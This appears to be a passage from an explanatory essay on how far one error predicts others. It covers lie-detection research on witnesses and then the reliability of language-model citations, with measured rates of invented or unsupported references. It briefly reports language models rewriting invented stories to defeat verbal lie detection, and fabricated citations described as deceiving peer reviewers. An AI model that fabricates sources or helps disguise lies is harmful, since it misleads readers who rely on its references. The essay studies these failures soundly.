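The witnesses in the memory experiments were trying to tell the truth, so their errors are not direct evidence about perjurers. A contradiction in court could still be a sign of lying. In Strömwall and Granhag's survey of police officers, prosecutors and judges, between 72 and 82 percent of each group said that truthful people tell more consistent stories than liars do.

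Experiments on this question gave two different answers. Granhag, Strömwall and colleagues sent pairs of people to lunch at a restaurant and had other pairs make up a story about one. The liars had time to prepare, and the interviewers asked in general terms what had happened. The liars were about as consistent as the truthful people, or slightly more so. Vrij, Fisher and colleagues ran a similar restaurant experiment but asked questions the liars had not expected, such as where the nearest other diners were sitting. These liars contradicted each other more than the truthful pairs did.

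Preparation probably explains the difference. Liars rehearse a story and repeat it, while honest people go back to the memory each time and may recall it differently, so an honest account can be less consistent than a false one. A contradiction is better evidence of lying when the question was hard to anticipate. A careful liar would have prepared dates like Li's, for example, so it is harder to infer deceit from her confusion about them.

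### True stories with lies in them

Even proof that a witness lied does not show how much of the testimony is false. *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* distinguishes outright lies, in which everything is false, from exaggerations, omissions and embedded lies, which are false elements in otherwise true stories. *Cues to deception* says that most liars seem to prefer embedded lies, and mentions a convicted murderer who told the truth about one part of the day and lied about another. This keeps ρ well below 1, because the liar deliberately surrounds the falsehood with statements that will survive a check.

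Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) measured how much of a deceptive account is false in *When lies are mostly truthful*. They asked 1,042 people to write about something that had happened to them, such as a speeding fine or a job interview, once truthfully and once with lies that would bring some advantage. The participants then marked their own lies. A typical deceptive account contained about five lies, which made up roughly a third of its words. More than a third of the lies came from the writer's own past experiences, so the false parts often described something that had happened at another time.

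One woman truthfully described driving home with her mother and her dog when an elderly driver ignored a stop sign and hit her car. When asked to lie to increase her claim for damage, she kept the journey, the traffic, the dog and the stop sign, but added that her mother's leg was badly hurt and that the other driver refused to admit fault. An insurer who checked the junction and found the stop sign would have confirmed a true statement without learning whether her mother was hurt.

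The one-third figure needs some caution because participants had instructions to alter a real event rather than invent one, which made a mostly true account almost inevitable. They also had only a chance of £50 for convincing the experts, and they did not risk prison. A perjurer with more to gain might lie more, or might lie less often but more carefully. Still, Loconte and Kleinberg cite earlier studies in which 67 and 86 percent of liars built their stories from real experiences, so the instructions alone do not explain the mixture of truth and lies.

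Such an account is also hard to recognize from its wording. The best of their computer programs, a small language model trained on these accounts, correctly told truthful versions from deceptive ones 64 percent of the time, when guessing would have been right half the time. It did better on accounts with more lies. Larger models might improve on this, but most of each deceptive account was true, so the two kinds of account overlap in material.

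The maxim also raises the question of whether lying in one part of an account changes what the witness says in the rest. Verigin, Meijer and colleagues (2020), in *The interaction of truthful and deceptive information*, had 144 people give a two-part statement and assigned each part to be true or false. How much detail people gave in the first part depended on whether the second would be true. In an exploratory analysis, lies were more detailed when they accompanied a true part than when they accompanied another lie.

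A second experiment, *Embedding lies into truthful stories does not affect their quality* (Verigin, Meijer and Vrij, 2020), compared a false passage inside a true story with a false passage inside an invented one. With 111 participants, it found no difference in the amount or quality of detail in the lies. This conflicts with the first experiment's finding about lies, but not directly, because the designs differed and that earlier finding was exploratory. Neither experiment gives a juror a reliable way to tell from the detail in a lie whether the story around it is true.

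The clearest evidence that dishonesty affects the true parts of an account comes from lies of omission. In *Verbal Indicators of Omission Lies*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2026) sent 145 people to follow a man through a town. He took money from a cash machine, collected a package in a shopping centre, and gave it to someone else in a park. Some participants then had to describe everything to an interviewer, while others had to hide either the meeting in the park or both meetings and the visit to the shopping centre. The researchers compared only the parts of the walk that all participants could describe truthfully.

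The people who were hiding something told the truth in the rest of their story, but they told it more vaguely. They used more of what the researchers call common-knowledge details, which are general remarks such as that the man walked towards the park. The gap was more than one standard deviation, which is large for this kind of research. The researchers found no solid evidence of a difference in the other five features they measured.

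These experiments cannot measure ρ for lies, because the researchers decided who would lie and about what. In the surveillance study, everyone hiding a meeting was free to tell the truth about the cash machine, so it would be circular to use their honesty about it as evidence that liars usually lie about only one subject. Jordan Motly decided for himself how much to hide when he kept the worst facts from the grand jury in *State v. Williams*. Loconte and Kleinberg's study comes closer to his situation, because its participants chose how many lies to tell and where to put them.

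### What a proven lie adds

Their figure of one third allows a rough calculation. Suppose nine witnesses in ten are honest and right 95 percent of the time, and the tenth lies in a third of his statements and tells the truth in the rest. A juror who knows nothing else should put the chance that any given statement is true at about 92 percent. If the juror finds an error but can't tell whether it was a lie, the chance that another statement from the same witness is true falls to about 83 percent, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.1.

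If the juror can prove the error was a lie, the witness must be the one in ten who lies, and the juror's belief in the witness's next statement falls further, to 67 percent. Wigmore was therefore right that a lie should count for more than a mistake. But on these assumptions, the liar's next statement is still twice as likely to be true as false, so the lie does not justify presuming the rest of the testimony false. It may still justify a verdict against the witness's side, particularly in a criminal trial, where 67 percent is far too low to convict.

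The calculation assumes that a witness lies at random, but a witness with a motive lies selectively. The woman in the car accident had good reason to exaggerate her mother's injuries but none to invent the traffic. If the insurer discovered that she had lied about the injured leg, it could still reasonably believe her about the stop sign, provided there was no dispute over who caused the crash. But it should put the probability that she is telling the truth much lower than 67 percent for the next item that would increase the payment.

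## Whether checkable detail marks a truthful account

A listener often has to judge an account before anyone has found an error in it. In 2014 the psychologists Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher proposed doing this by counting the details that someone could check. Their method, the verifiability approach, does not require checking any of them. They assumed that liars avoid such details, which would make an account with many of them more likely to be true.

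People tend to believe detailed accounts, so a liar wants to give plenty of detail. But any false detail that an investigator can check may expose the lie, so a liar would choose details that nobody can check. *Applying the Verifiability Approach to Deception Detection in Alibi Witness Situations* (Vernham, Vrij and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a speaker who reports seeing some joggers in the park with one who reports running into his friend George, from rugby, on entering the park at 9:15. The police can ask George, but they are unlikely ever to find the joggers.

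### How researchers count checkable details

Researchers first mark every detail about what the speaker saw, heard or did, and about where and when it happened. They then count a detail as verifiable if it is part of an activity that the speaker did with an identifiable person, that such a person witnessed, or that left a record, such as a card payment or security footage. They count all other details as unverifiable.

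*The verifiability approach to deception detection* (Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a student's account of buying lunch on campus. The student chose a tempeh sandwich in the cafeteria, and the person at the counter said it would take five minutes. The coders ignored the student's remarks about having skipped breakfast and feeling overwhelmed, because the first is a reason and the second an emotion. They counted the exchange at the counter as verifiable even though the student didn't name the worker, since an investigator who knew the place and time could find out who was working there.

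A detail can be verifiable without supporting the claim in dispute. Vernham and colleagues sent some pairs of friends to a park together. In other pairs, one friend went to the park alone while the other stole £20 from a purse in an office. Every pair then had to claim that both friends had been in the park. In the lying pairs, the friend who had gone could describe the park accurately, but that description would not show that the other friend was there. The researchers therefore separately counted the details that would prove the two were together. "I was with him" counted only if a third person or a camera could confirm it. Honest pairs gave more of these details than lying pairs. Writing a joint statement increased the number for honest pairs but not for lying pairs.

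Many studies also use an information protocol. Before the speakers give their accounts, the interviewer explains what a verifiable detail is and warns that someone may check theirs. An honest speaker can then try to remember a receipt or a phone call, while a liar would have to invent one and risk being caught. The warning should therefore widen the difference in how many verifiable details the two groups give, whereas most lie-detection methods work less well once people know how they work.

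### How much liars and truth tellers differ

Two meta-analyses have combined the results of these experiments. *The Verifiability Approach* (2021), by Palena, Caso, Vrij and Nahari, pooled 20 comparisons involving 1,532 people and found that truth tellers gave more verifiable details, with an average effect of 0.42. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021), by Verschuere, Bogaard and Meijer, pooled 28 comparisons and found an effect of 0.49, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.74. Both effects are the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread within a group.

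At an effect size of 0.5, the scores of liars and truth tellers overlap by about 80 percent, according to Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues. If someone picks one truth teller and one liar at random, the truth teller has the higher score 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Those figures assume that scores in each group follow a bell curve with equal spread. Under the same assumption, a judge who believed everyone scoring above the midpoint between the two averages, and nobody below it, would be right about 60 percent of the time.

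| Effect | Overlap between the groups | Chance that a random truth teller outscores a random liar | Accuracy with the best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 (average of 20 comparisons) | 83% | 62% | 58% |
| 0.49 (average of 28 comparisons) | 81% | 64% | 60% |
| 0.94 (alibis only) | 64% | 75% | 68% |

A score above the cutoff is about 1.5 times as likely from a truth teller as from a liar. By Bayes' rule, a juror who gave an account a 50 percent chance of being true should raise that to 60 percent after seeing such a score. The score is some evidence of truthfulness, but too little to outweigh a strong reason for doubt.

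The alibi figure from the larger meta-analysis, quoted in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic* (Lob, Chakir and colleagues, 2024), is more encouraging. An innocent suspect was somewhere else and may be able to name the people who were there, while a guilty one has to invent the whole visit. But the same meta-analysis found a smaller effect in experiments that gave speakers an incentive to seem credible. Defendants and asylum applicants have a far stronger incentive than any experimenter can offer, so the averages may well overstate how useful the method would be in court.

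*Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars* proposes that liars pad their stories with unverifiable details, but neither meta-analysis found good evidence that they give more of these than truth tellers do. That idea therefore has much less support than the idea that liars leave out checkable details.

### An independent replication

When Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues planned their experiment, a recent review had found 13 published reports on the method, and each had at least one of the method's three inventors as an author. The new team had no connection to the inventors. They repeated the part of a 2014 experiment that had used the information protocol, and they registered their predictions and coding rules before collecting data. Fixing the rules in advance is useful because coding statements for signs of deception leaves researchers enough freedom to produce false positives, as *Reproducibility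 in lie detection research* (2025) warns.

Of the 72 participants, 34 stole a statistics exam from a mailbox at the University of Amsterdam and copied it, and the other 38 spent 15 minutes on ordinary campus business. The experimenters then accused all of them of the theft. Each participant heard the warning about verifiable details, had ten minutes to prepare, and wrote an alibi.

In the replication, truth tellers gave an average of 7.18 verifiable details and liars 3.76, an effect of 0.50. This met the registered criterion for success, a statistically significant difference in the predicted direction. But one truth teller gave 43 verifiable details, and without that person the effect falls to 0.46 and the confidence interval just includes zero. The original effect was more than twice as large, at 1.14. Truth tellers in that study had 30 minutes on campus instead of 15, so they may have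 had more to report.

Counting all details, verifiable or not, separated liars from truth tellers better (an effect of 0.80) than counting only the verifiable ones. The same was true of the original data, where the effect was 1.56 for all details and 1.14 for verifiable ones. If counting everything works better, there is little reason for the second step of the coding, which is to go through each statement again and judge what an investigator could check.

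The replication also casts some doubt on the explanation that liars fear exposure. Only 46 percent of participants thought the interviewer was likely to check their details. The effect was somewhat larger among those 33 people, at 0.64, as the theory predicts, but the group was too small to show that fear made the difference. Another explanation is that truth tellers could recall a real quarter of an hour, while liars had to make one up. Both explanations are probably partly true, in which case a human liar who adds a false detail has to make the effort of inventing it and also risks being caught.

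### Feigned illness

The method has worked least well on people who fake symptoms. Pain and fatigue leave no record, so a sick person may have little verifiable detail to give. In a 2019 experiment with feigned post-traumatic stress disorder, the effect was −0.03, practically zero. In other experiments by the same group, people faking symptoms responded to the information protocol by inventing verifiable details and wrote longer statements than truthful people did, the opposite of what the protocol's warning is supposed to achieve. They may reasonably expect that nobody will check a detail such as an invented visit to a pharmacy.

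Ribatti, Lanciano and Curci (2026), in *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach*, got a much better result. In an online study, they asked 410 people to write to a doctor for a sick-leave certificate, describing their symptoms, medicines and contacts. Half had reported a past COVID-19 infection and described it, and the other half had never been infected and made one up. The warning raised the honest writers' average from 4.66 verifiable details to 10.96, but left the others at about 2.3. Without the warning, verifiable details made up 27 percent of the honest accounts and 28 percent of the invented ones.

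With the warning, the gap between the groups was about four times the typical spread within them, or roughly eight times the average effect in the meta-analyses. A result this much larger than average needs independent replication before any doctor relies on it. Ribatti and colleagues did not verify the infections or any of the details. The people who wrote the accounts also gained nothing by seeming credible, while someone who wants paid leave has more reason to invent a convincing pharmacy visit.

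### Judging by detail alone

Counting details takes training that jurors don't have. In experiments, ordinary people correctly judge whether someone is lying about 54 percent of the time. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, suspected that people do badly because they combine too many weak clues, such as whether a speaker looks away. In nine studies, they tested whether people would do better with a single good clue.

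In two of the studies, 338 people read alibis from an experiment with a staged exam theft. Some rated whether each alibi was truthful, by any clue they liked. Others rated only how detailed or how verifiable it was, without knowing that the study was about lying. When the researchers turned the average ratings into verdicts, those based on truthfulness ratings were right 50 to 52 percent of the time, those based on detail 65 to 67 percent, and those based on verifiability 69 or 70 percent. In another study, four interviewers questioned 44 people face to face and judged an account truthful if it scored at least six out of ten for detail. They were right 79 percent of the time.

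In the last two studies, judges who used detail alone did better than judges who used four clues including detail, by about five and seven percentage points. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025) repeated this comparison with 549 people in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*. Detail alone gave 67 percent accuracy with a fixed cutoff and 62.4 percent without one, against 64.2 percent for the four clues. The advantage over several good clues is therefore small and may depend on the cutoff. The replication did not test the larger advantage over unguided judgment, which Lob and colleagues found again in three further studies. However, their judges did somewhat worse when truth tellers looked away and liars held the viewer's gaze, so the rule did not fully protect them from the stereotype that liars look away.

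But a rule that rewards detail will fail whenever a liar supplies enough of it. In one experiment, reported in *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, Arabic-speaking observers who watched a deceptive interviewee recognized the deception 43 percent of the time without instructions, but only 23 percent of the time when told to look for detail. The instruction made them more inclined to believe what they heard.

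Liars can now use a language model to supply that detail. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) reports that after a model rewrote invented autobiographical stories to seem truthful, people who judged by detail could no longer tell them from real ones.

### Why specific detail is cheap for a language model

A person who invents a meeting with George has to think of a plausible friend, remember the story, and worry that someone will phone him. A language model can write an invented author's name as easily as a real one, and the prospect of embarrassment or prosecution does not deter it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that training can favour a plausible completion over an accurate expression of uncertainty.

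A developer can change this to some extent by checking references during training and penalizing those that don't exist. That may make invented citations much rarer, but it doesn't make the remaining ones vaguer, and the verifiability approach detects liars by their vagueness.

In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian gave four models 144 research questions and asked for a paragraph with a reference list, without letting the models search. The references that failed the researchers' checks often combined a respected journal, surnames from the right field and a title close to a real one. Some also had no DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to articles, or an invalid one.

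Each part of a fabricated citation can pass a quick check because it is real or resembles something real. A cardiologist might recognize the journal and the surnames and see no reason to search for the article.

A near-miss title can also make a citation seem more relevant than the original title would. *CiteAudit* lists replacing a key term as one way titles go wrong, along with fluent paraphrase and inventing a new title on the same topic. Suppose a real trial is called "Weight loss and blood pressure in adults with obesity." If a model writes "stroke" in place of "blood pressure," the citation appears to be evidence about strokes, which the trial didn't study.

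Some parts of a citation can also be right when others are wrong, so confirming the title does not confirm the authors. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced verifiable references about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but named the correct authors less than half as often.

Invented citations have deceived specialists. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 100 of them from 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Three to five expert reviewers had passed each paper before GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, found the citations. Ansari judged 66 to be complete inventions and 27 to be mixtures of real and false details. One of the mixtures cited a real paper on AI reasoning but left out two of its authors, added someone who had not worked on it,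 and named the wrong conference.

Some of the 100 references had an identifier that worked but led to an unrelated paper. This was the main fault in 4 and a secondary fault in another 29. Under the verifiability approach, a working link is an excellent detail because anyone can check it in seconds. But a reader who clicks on it, sees a scholarly article and looks no further will be more confident in a false reference.

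Ansari describes these citations as layered deceptions whose structure "anticipates how humans verify citations superficially," but imitation alone could explain that structure. Real references contain familiar names, respectable journals and identifiers, so a good imitation will contain them too, and a hurried reader looks at those features. Ansari also stresses that every citation had more than one kind of fault, but this was partly a product of the coding procedure, which gave each citation both a primary and a secondary category. The sample is also selective, because it includes only invented citations that authors and reviewers had missed. Even so, two of them were published with "Firstname Lastname" in place of an author's name.

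A model can also keep giving as much detail when its knowledge runs out. In one condition of the experiment by Zhao, Tang and Qian, the models had to cite only work from a recent range of years. GPT-4o still gave five references per answer, and almost all had a date in the right range. But the share that the researchers' software could match to a real work fell from 23.5 percent to 1.9 percent. A person who knew few recent papers would probably have offered fewer references or been vague about the dates. GPT-4o is an old model and had no search tool here, so the percentages are no guide to current systems. They do show that a list can be complete and correctly formatted even when few of its references can be matched to real works.

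Suppose a model attaches a full reference to 98 percent of its true claims and 96 percent of its false ones. The ratio of these rates is 1.02, so by Bayes' rule the presence of a reference should hardly change a reader's belief in the claim. The ratio was about 1.5 for a human account with a lot of verifiable detail. Such detail is some evidence even before anyone checks it, because it is harder or riskier for a liar to provide. A model's citation provides almost no evidence until a reader opens the source and finds that it supports the claim.

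### Telling a model that someone will check

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether a warning like the one in the information protocol would improve a model's citations. Zhao, Tang and Qian compared five sets of instructions, but none included a warning that anyone would check the references.

One of the five did concern sources, telling the models not to claim access to memorized training documents. It did not make their references more reliable. The share that matched a real work fell from 23.5 to 17.5 percent for GPT-4o, and from 38.1 to 34.9 percent for Claude Sonnet, a change small enough to be chance. The models also left out DOIs more often, most noticeably Llama 3.1, whose share of references with a DOI fell by 11.4 percentage points. Under this instruction, then, the models gave less of the most checkable detail, whereas the information protocol leads honest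 people to add it. The models may have taken an instruction about documents as a reason to omit document identifiers, which is a simpler explanation than careful lying, though the behaviour looks similar.

A warning might still help a model that can search, if it led the model to open more sources before citing them. A model without search could only leave out doubtful references, and it would need some internal signal of which ones were doubtful. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) offers indirect evidence that models can learn to use such a signal. It trained models to question their own answers to short factual questions, and they then gave fewer false answers while still answering most of the questions. But that took additional training, so it doesn't show that a warning in the prompt would have the same effect.

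An experiment on such warnings would have to count the references as well as check them. Suppose an unwarned model gives ten references, six of them real, and a warned one gives four, all real. The share of real references rises from 60 to 100 percent, but the reader loses two real sources along with the four invented ones.

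## How far a bad citation predicts other errors in an AI answer

Once a reader has found one bad citation, the chance that another statement in the answer is right depends on how often the model is right in general (μ in the earlier formula) and on the error correlation, ρ. Researchers have measured μ many times, at least for citations, but have hardly measured ρ.

### Citations from memory

Models that cite without searching invent a large share of their references. Naser asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The share missing from the catalogues ranged from 11.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It was 23 percent for GPT-5-nano, 29 percent for DeepSeek V3.1, 34 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, and between 45 and 50 percent for the other five (GPT-4o-mini, Kimi K2.5, Mistral Small 3, Claude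 Haiku 3.5 and Llama 4 Scout).

Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5, so newer models were not always better. Part of GPT-5-mini's advantage may come from leaving out doubtful references, since it gave only 3,555 references while every model outside the GPT-5 family gave at least 6,800.

The range is even wider in *GhostCite*, which tested 13 models on 40 areas of computer science and collected 375,440 references. Depending on the model, 14 to 95 percent of the references had no close match by title. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may well invent fewer.

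### Citations from a search

AI systems that can search the web invent fewer citations, but they still invent some. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* classed a dead web address as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of it. By that test, ten systems, mostly from 2024 and 2025, invented between 3 and 13 percent of the addresses they cited. In a separate test, three models with web search answered expert questions in 32 fields. The share of dead links was 4.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5 percent for GPT-5.1 and 9.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It fell below 1 percent for all three when they could run a link checker on their own answers.

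A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write cited reports. They checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence that cited it, using a language model for the last two checks. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

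| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's Codex scored between 45 and 59 percent on support. The three open models (OSS-120B, Llama 4 Maverick and Pixtral Large) usually failed to produce a cited report.

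The support figures are probably somewhat too low, because the scoring counted a fact as unsupported when the judge was uncertain. It also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some the citation may not have been meant to cover. But these rules alone don't easily explain the large gap between how many links open and how many of the pages support the claim.

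When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79 to 17 percent and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80 to 58 percent, though more than 92 percent of the links still opened. They suspect that a model that has retrieved many pages mixes up which page contained which fact.

These rates affect how surprised a reader should be by a bad citation. If half of a system's citations fail to support their claims, a reader who finds one bad citation among ten has learned little, because the other nine were already doubtful.

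### Existence and support

The only way to discover that a citation doesn't support a claim is to read the cited work, and language models are surprisingly bad at this check. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested 14 model configurations on legal citations, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model received a passage from a court opinion or a lawyer's brief, along with the text of the cited page or document, and had to decide whether the citation supported the passage.

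Verma had deliberately introduced errors into some of the citations. In the version easiest to detect, the citation pointed to a case from an unrelated document. In the hardest, it named the right case but the wrong page, such as page 112 instead of page 105. Both citations would pass a database search because the cases they name are real.

The models caught 93 to 100 percent of the wrong cases, but only 37 to 61 percent of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs. They accepted the other wrong pages because those pages discussed the same subject. Even with extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 missed 40 percent of the wrong pages in opinions and 18 percent in briefs.

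Some of these misses may be excusable, because a neighbouring page can support the same point. Three legal analysts who labelled a sample agreed with Verma's labels 84 to 88 percent of the time on average. The models that caught more errors also tended to reject more good citations. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught 61 percent of the wrong pages but rejected 35 percent of the good citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37 percent of the wrong pages and rejected 4 percent of the good citations.

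A reference can also have every detail right and still be to the wrong work. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 computer science papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and asked for full references. With web search, the model got 28.2 percent completely right and put wrong details into 6.7 percent. When software copied each record from a bibliographic database, 82.7 percent were completely right and none had wrong details. But the share of references to the wrong paper fell only from 18.6 percent to 15.7 percent. Copying records directly would therefore make citations with wrong details rarer, but would leave many that don't support the claims they are attached to.

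### Estimates of the correlation

To measure directly how far a bad citation predicts other errors, a researcher would check every citation and claim in a large set of answers, then compare how often the claims are wrong in answers with and without a bad citation. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) notes that standard scoring methods treat claims as independent even when many come from the same answer, which may be one reason for the gap.

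The closest evidence about claims comes from a small study of newsroom tools. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 documents on the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States and asked questions about them. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one statement that the documents did not support. The faulty answers averaged 1.5 such statements each for ChatGPT, 3 for NotebookLM and 4 for Gemini.

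Their percentages imply about 36 unsupported statements. If these had been spread at random over the 40 answers, about 24 answers would have contained at least one, twice the actual number, so the errors clustered. But a single annotator identified them, and some of the clustering reflects differences between the tools and between the questions. ChatGPT and Gemini both made errors on the most specific question, however many documents they had. Most of the errors were overconfident interpretations, such as presenting a senator's opinion as fact, rather than invented sources.

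In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic questions and answers with the errors marked, 78 percent of the answers that contained an error contained only one. That is weak evidence against clustering, because an answer that makes only one or two claims has little room for a second error.

For references, a rough value of ρ can be worked out from *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, in which Zhao, Tang and Qian asked four models without search for five references per answer. They calculated their margins of error by resampling whole answers. If the references in an answer tend to be real or unreal together, the margins come out wider than they would for the same number of unrelated references. A standard formula converts the difference into ρ:

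(actual standard error ÷ standard error if unrelated)² = 1 + (references per answer − 1) × ρ

For GPT-4o, 23.5 percent of the references matched a real work. The published margin implies a standard error of about 2.35 percentage points, compared with 1.58 if the references had been independent. The square of the ratio between these errors is about 2.2, so ρ is about 0.3. The next table shows the same calculation for all four models, along with the results of the earlier formulas for a second reference.

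| Model | Share of references matched | Approximate ρ | Next reference matches, after one that didn't | Next reference matches, after one that did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38% | 0.16 | 32% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 0.30 | 16% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9% | 0.15 | 8% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 0.06 | 6% | 12% |

The juror learned a lot from catching the warehouse clerk in an error because the clerk was usually right. These models were usually wrong, so a real reference is more informative than a bad one. Finding one real reference from GPT-4o nearly doubles the chance that its next one is real, from 24 to 46 percent.

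With a more accurate system, the reader is back in the clerk's situation. Suppose 95 percent of the system's references are sound and the correlation between errors in the same answer (ρ) is 0.16. After one bad reference, the chance that any other is bad rises from 5 to 20 percent. The reader of a ten-citation answer should expect about 1.8 bad references among the other nine, instead of 0.5.

These values of ρ are very approximate. They come from old models, and the matching software sometimes missed real references. They also apply only to the correlation between references. A reference and a claim can be wrong for different reasons, so the correlation between a bad reference and a false claim elsewhere in the answer could be much lower.

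### Errors that lead to other errors

Because a language model continues its own text, an early mistake can misdirect the rest of an answer. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) gives an example from aircraft engineering. An expert asked about "BVI noise", meaning blade vortex interaction noise. The system took "BVI" to mean "boundary value problem" and went on to discuss the wrong kind of sound source. Anyone who noticed the first mistake would have had good reason to discard what followed.

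Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested this effect on three models, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B. They asked the models 200 obscure factual questions and selected 111 replies in which the model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. For example, a reply might name the wrong university for a little-known chemist and then describe the chemist's teachers there. Sadi and colleagues cut each reply off at the wrong fact, inserted the right one, and let the model continue.

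A later error appeared in 92.5 percent of the replies with the original false fact and in 48.1 percent of those with the correct one. This looks like strong evidence that the first error caused many of the others, and that a model can recover once somebody corrects it.

Two further tests count against the second part. Inserting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much as inserting the right one. When Sadi and colleagues asked each question again on its own, the models gave the right answer for only 2 of the 111, so the errors had rarely replaced a right answer the models could otherwise give.

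Their selection of replies may also exaggerate the fall. They chose replies in which the model had already built on a mistake, so nearly all had later errors from the start, and almost any fresh continuation was likely to do better. The 48.1 percent figure is more useful to a reader. Even after someone corrected the first error, nearly half of the replies went wrong again, which suggests that the model lacked reliable information about the whole subject.

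Search adds another way for errors to spread, because several statements may rest on one false page. In a separate experiment, Sadi and colleagues inserted a false sentence, such as one naming Sydney as Australia's capital, into short texts and tested small models built on attention, the mechanism behind most chatbots. With the longer of these texts, all but the smallest model repeated the falsehood at least 93 percent of the time, even on facts they had answered correctly without the text. This was partly because the prompt told them to answer only from the text, but systems that answer from retrieved pages often work under similar instructions.

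### Fabrications inside a research agent

A research agent divides the work of writing a cited report among several components, each with its own language model. Typically, a searcher summarizes web pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced unsupported sentences in such reports to the component that introduced the fault. They studied three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit.

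In one case, a searcher made up a claim, and the researcher and the orchestrator both repeated it without changing it. In another, the researcher made up the claim, and the orchestrator restated it more generally and kept the citations. Hirsch and colleagues also found statistics that passed unchanged from one component to the next, with a citation that never supported them.

Anyone reading the final report would see a claim with a normal citation. If the orchestrator used the same faulty note for several sentences, all of them would be wrong, and finding an error in one would be a good reason to suspect the others. A bad citation in a section based on different notes would be much weaker evidence against them.

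Most faults did not travel this far. In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7 percent of the errors in the final report, and in TrajectoryKit it introduced all of them. Long chains of fabrication occur, but they are not the main cause of bad citations in these reports.

### Topics the model knows poorly

Errors also cluster because a model's knowledge varies greatly from subject to subject. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B about two data protection laws, the European Union's GDPR and its Saudi counterpart. When asked only which article governs a given matter, the models were right 94 to 100 percent of the time on the GDPR but 7 to 40 percent of the time on the Saudi law. Whether the question was in English or Arabic made no consistent difference.

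Alrajeh's counts show how much topic alone can contribute to ρ. Across all question types, the models cited a wrong article in about 4 percent of replies on the GDPR and 44 percent of replies on the Saudi law, or 24 percent overall. If someone sees one wrong citation without knowing which law it concerns, it probably concerns the Saudi law. The expected error rate for another question on the same law therefore rises from 24 to about 41 percent, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.2.

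A reader who knows the question is about Saudi law should have expected 44 percent from the start, so the error adds no information about the topic. A bad citation is more informative when the reader had no reason to think the subject was difficult for the model.

Other studies show the same pattern. All ten models Naser tested invented more references when he asked for recent work than for classics. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations*, 17.4 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on healthcare were dead, compared with 4.0 percent on mathematics. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites Niimi's finding that models reproduce a reference more accurately the more often other works have cited it. This is probably because such references appear many times in the training text.

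Niimi's finding also limits what we can infer from a bad reference, because a well-known fact may have an obscure source. A model's training data may include thousands of statements that smoking causes lung cancer, but only one or two mentions of a particular Norwegian study on the subject. If the model cites that study and gets the authors wrong, the mistake comes from the study's obscurity and is no reason to doubt the claim.

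### Bad citations on sound claims

Claims and citations can therefore fail separately. An answer can also contain errors with unrelated causes. *DECK* (2026), which classifies false answers by how confident and consistent a model is, gives the example of a biography that repeats a common misconception and makes up obscure dates. Finding the made-up dates would not help a reader identify the misconception, which the model would repeat every time it was asked.

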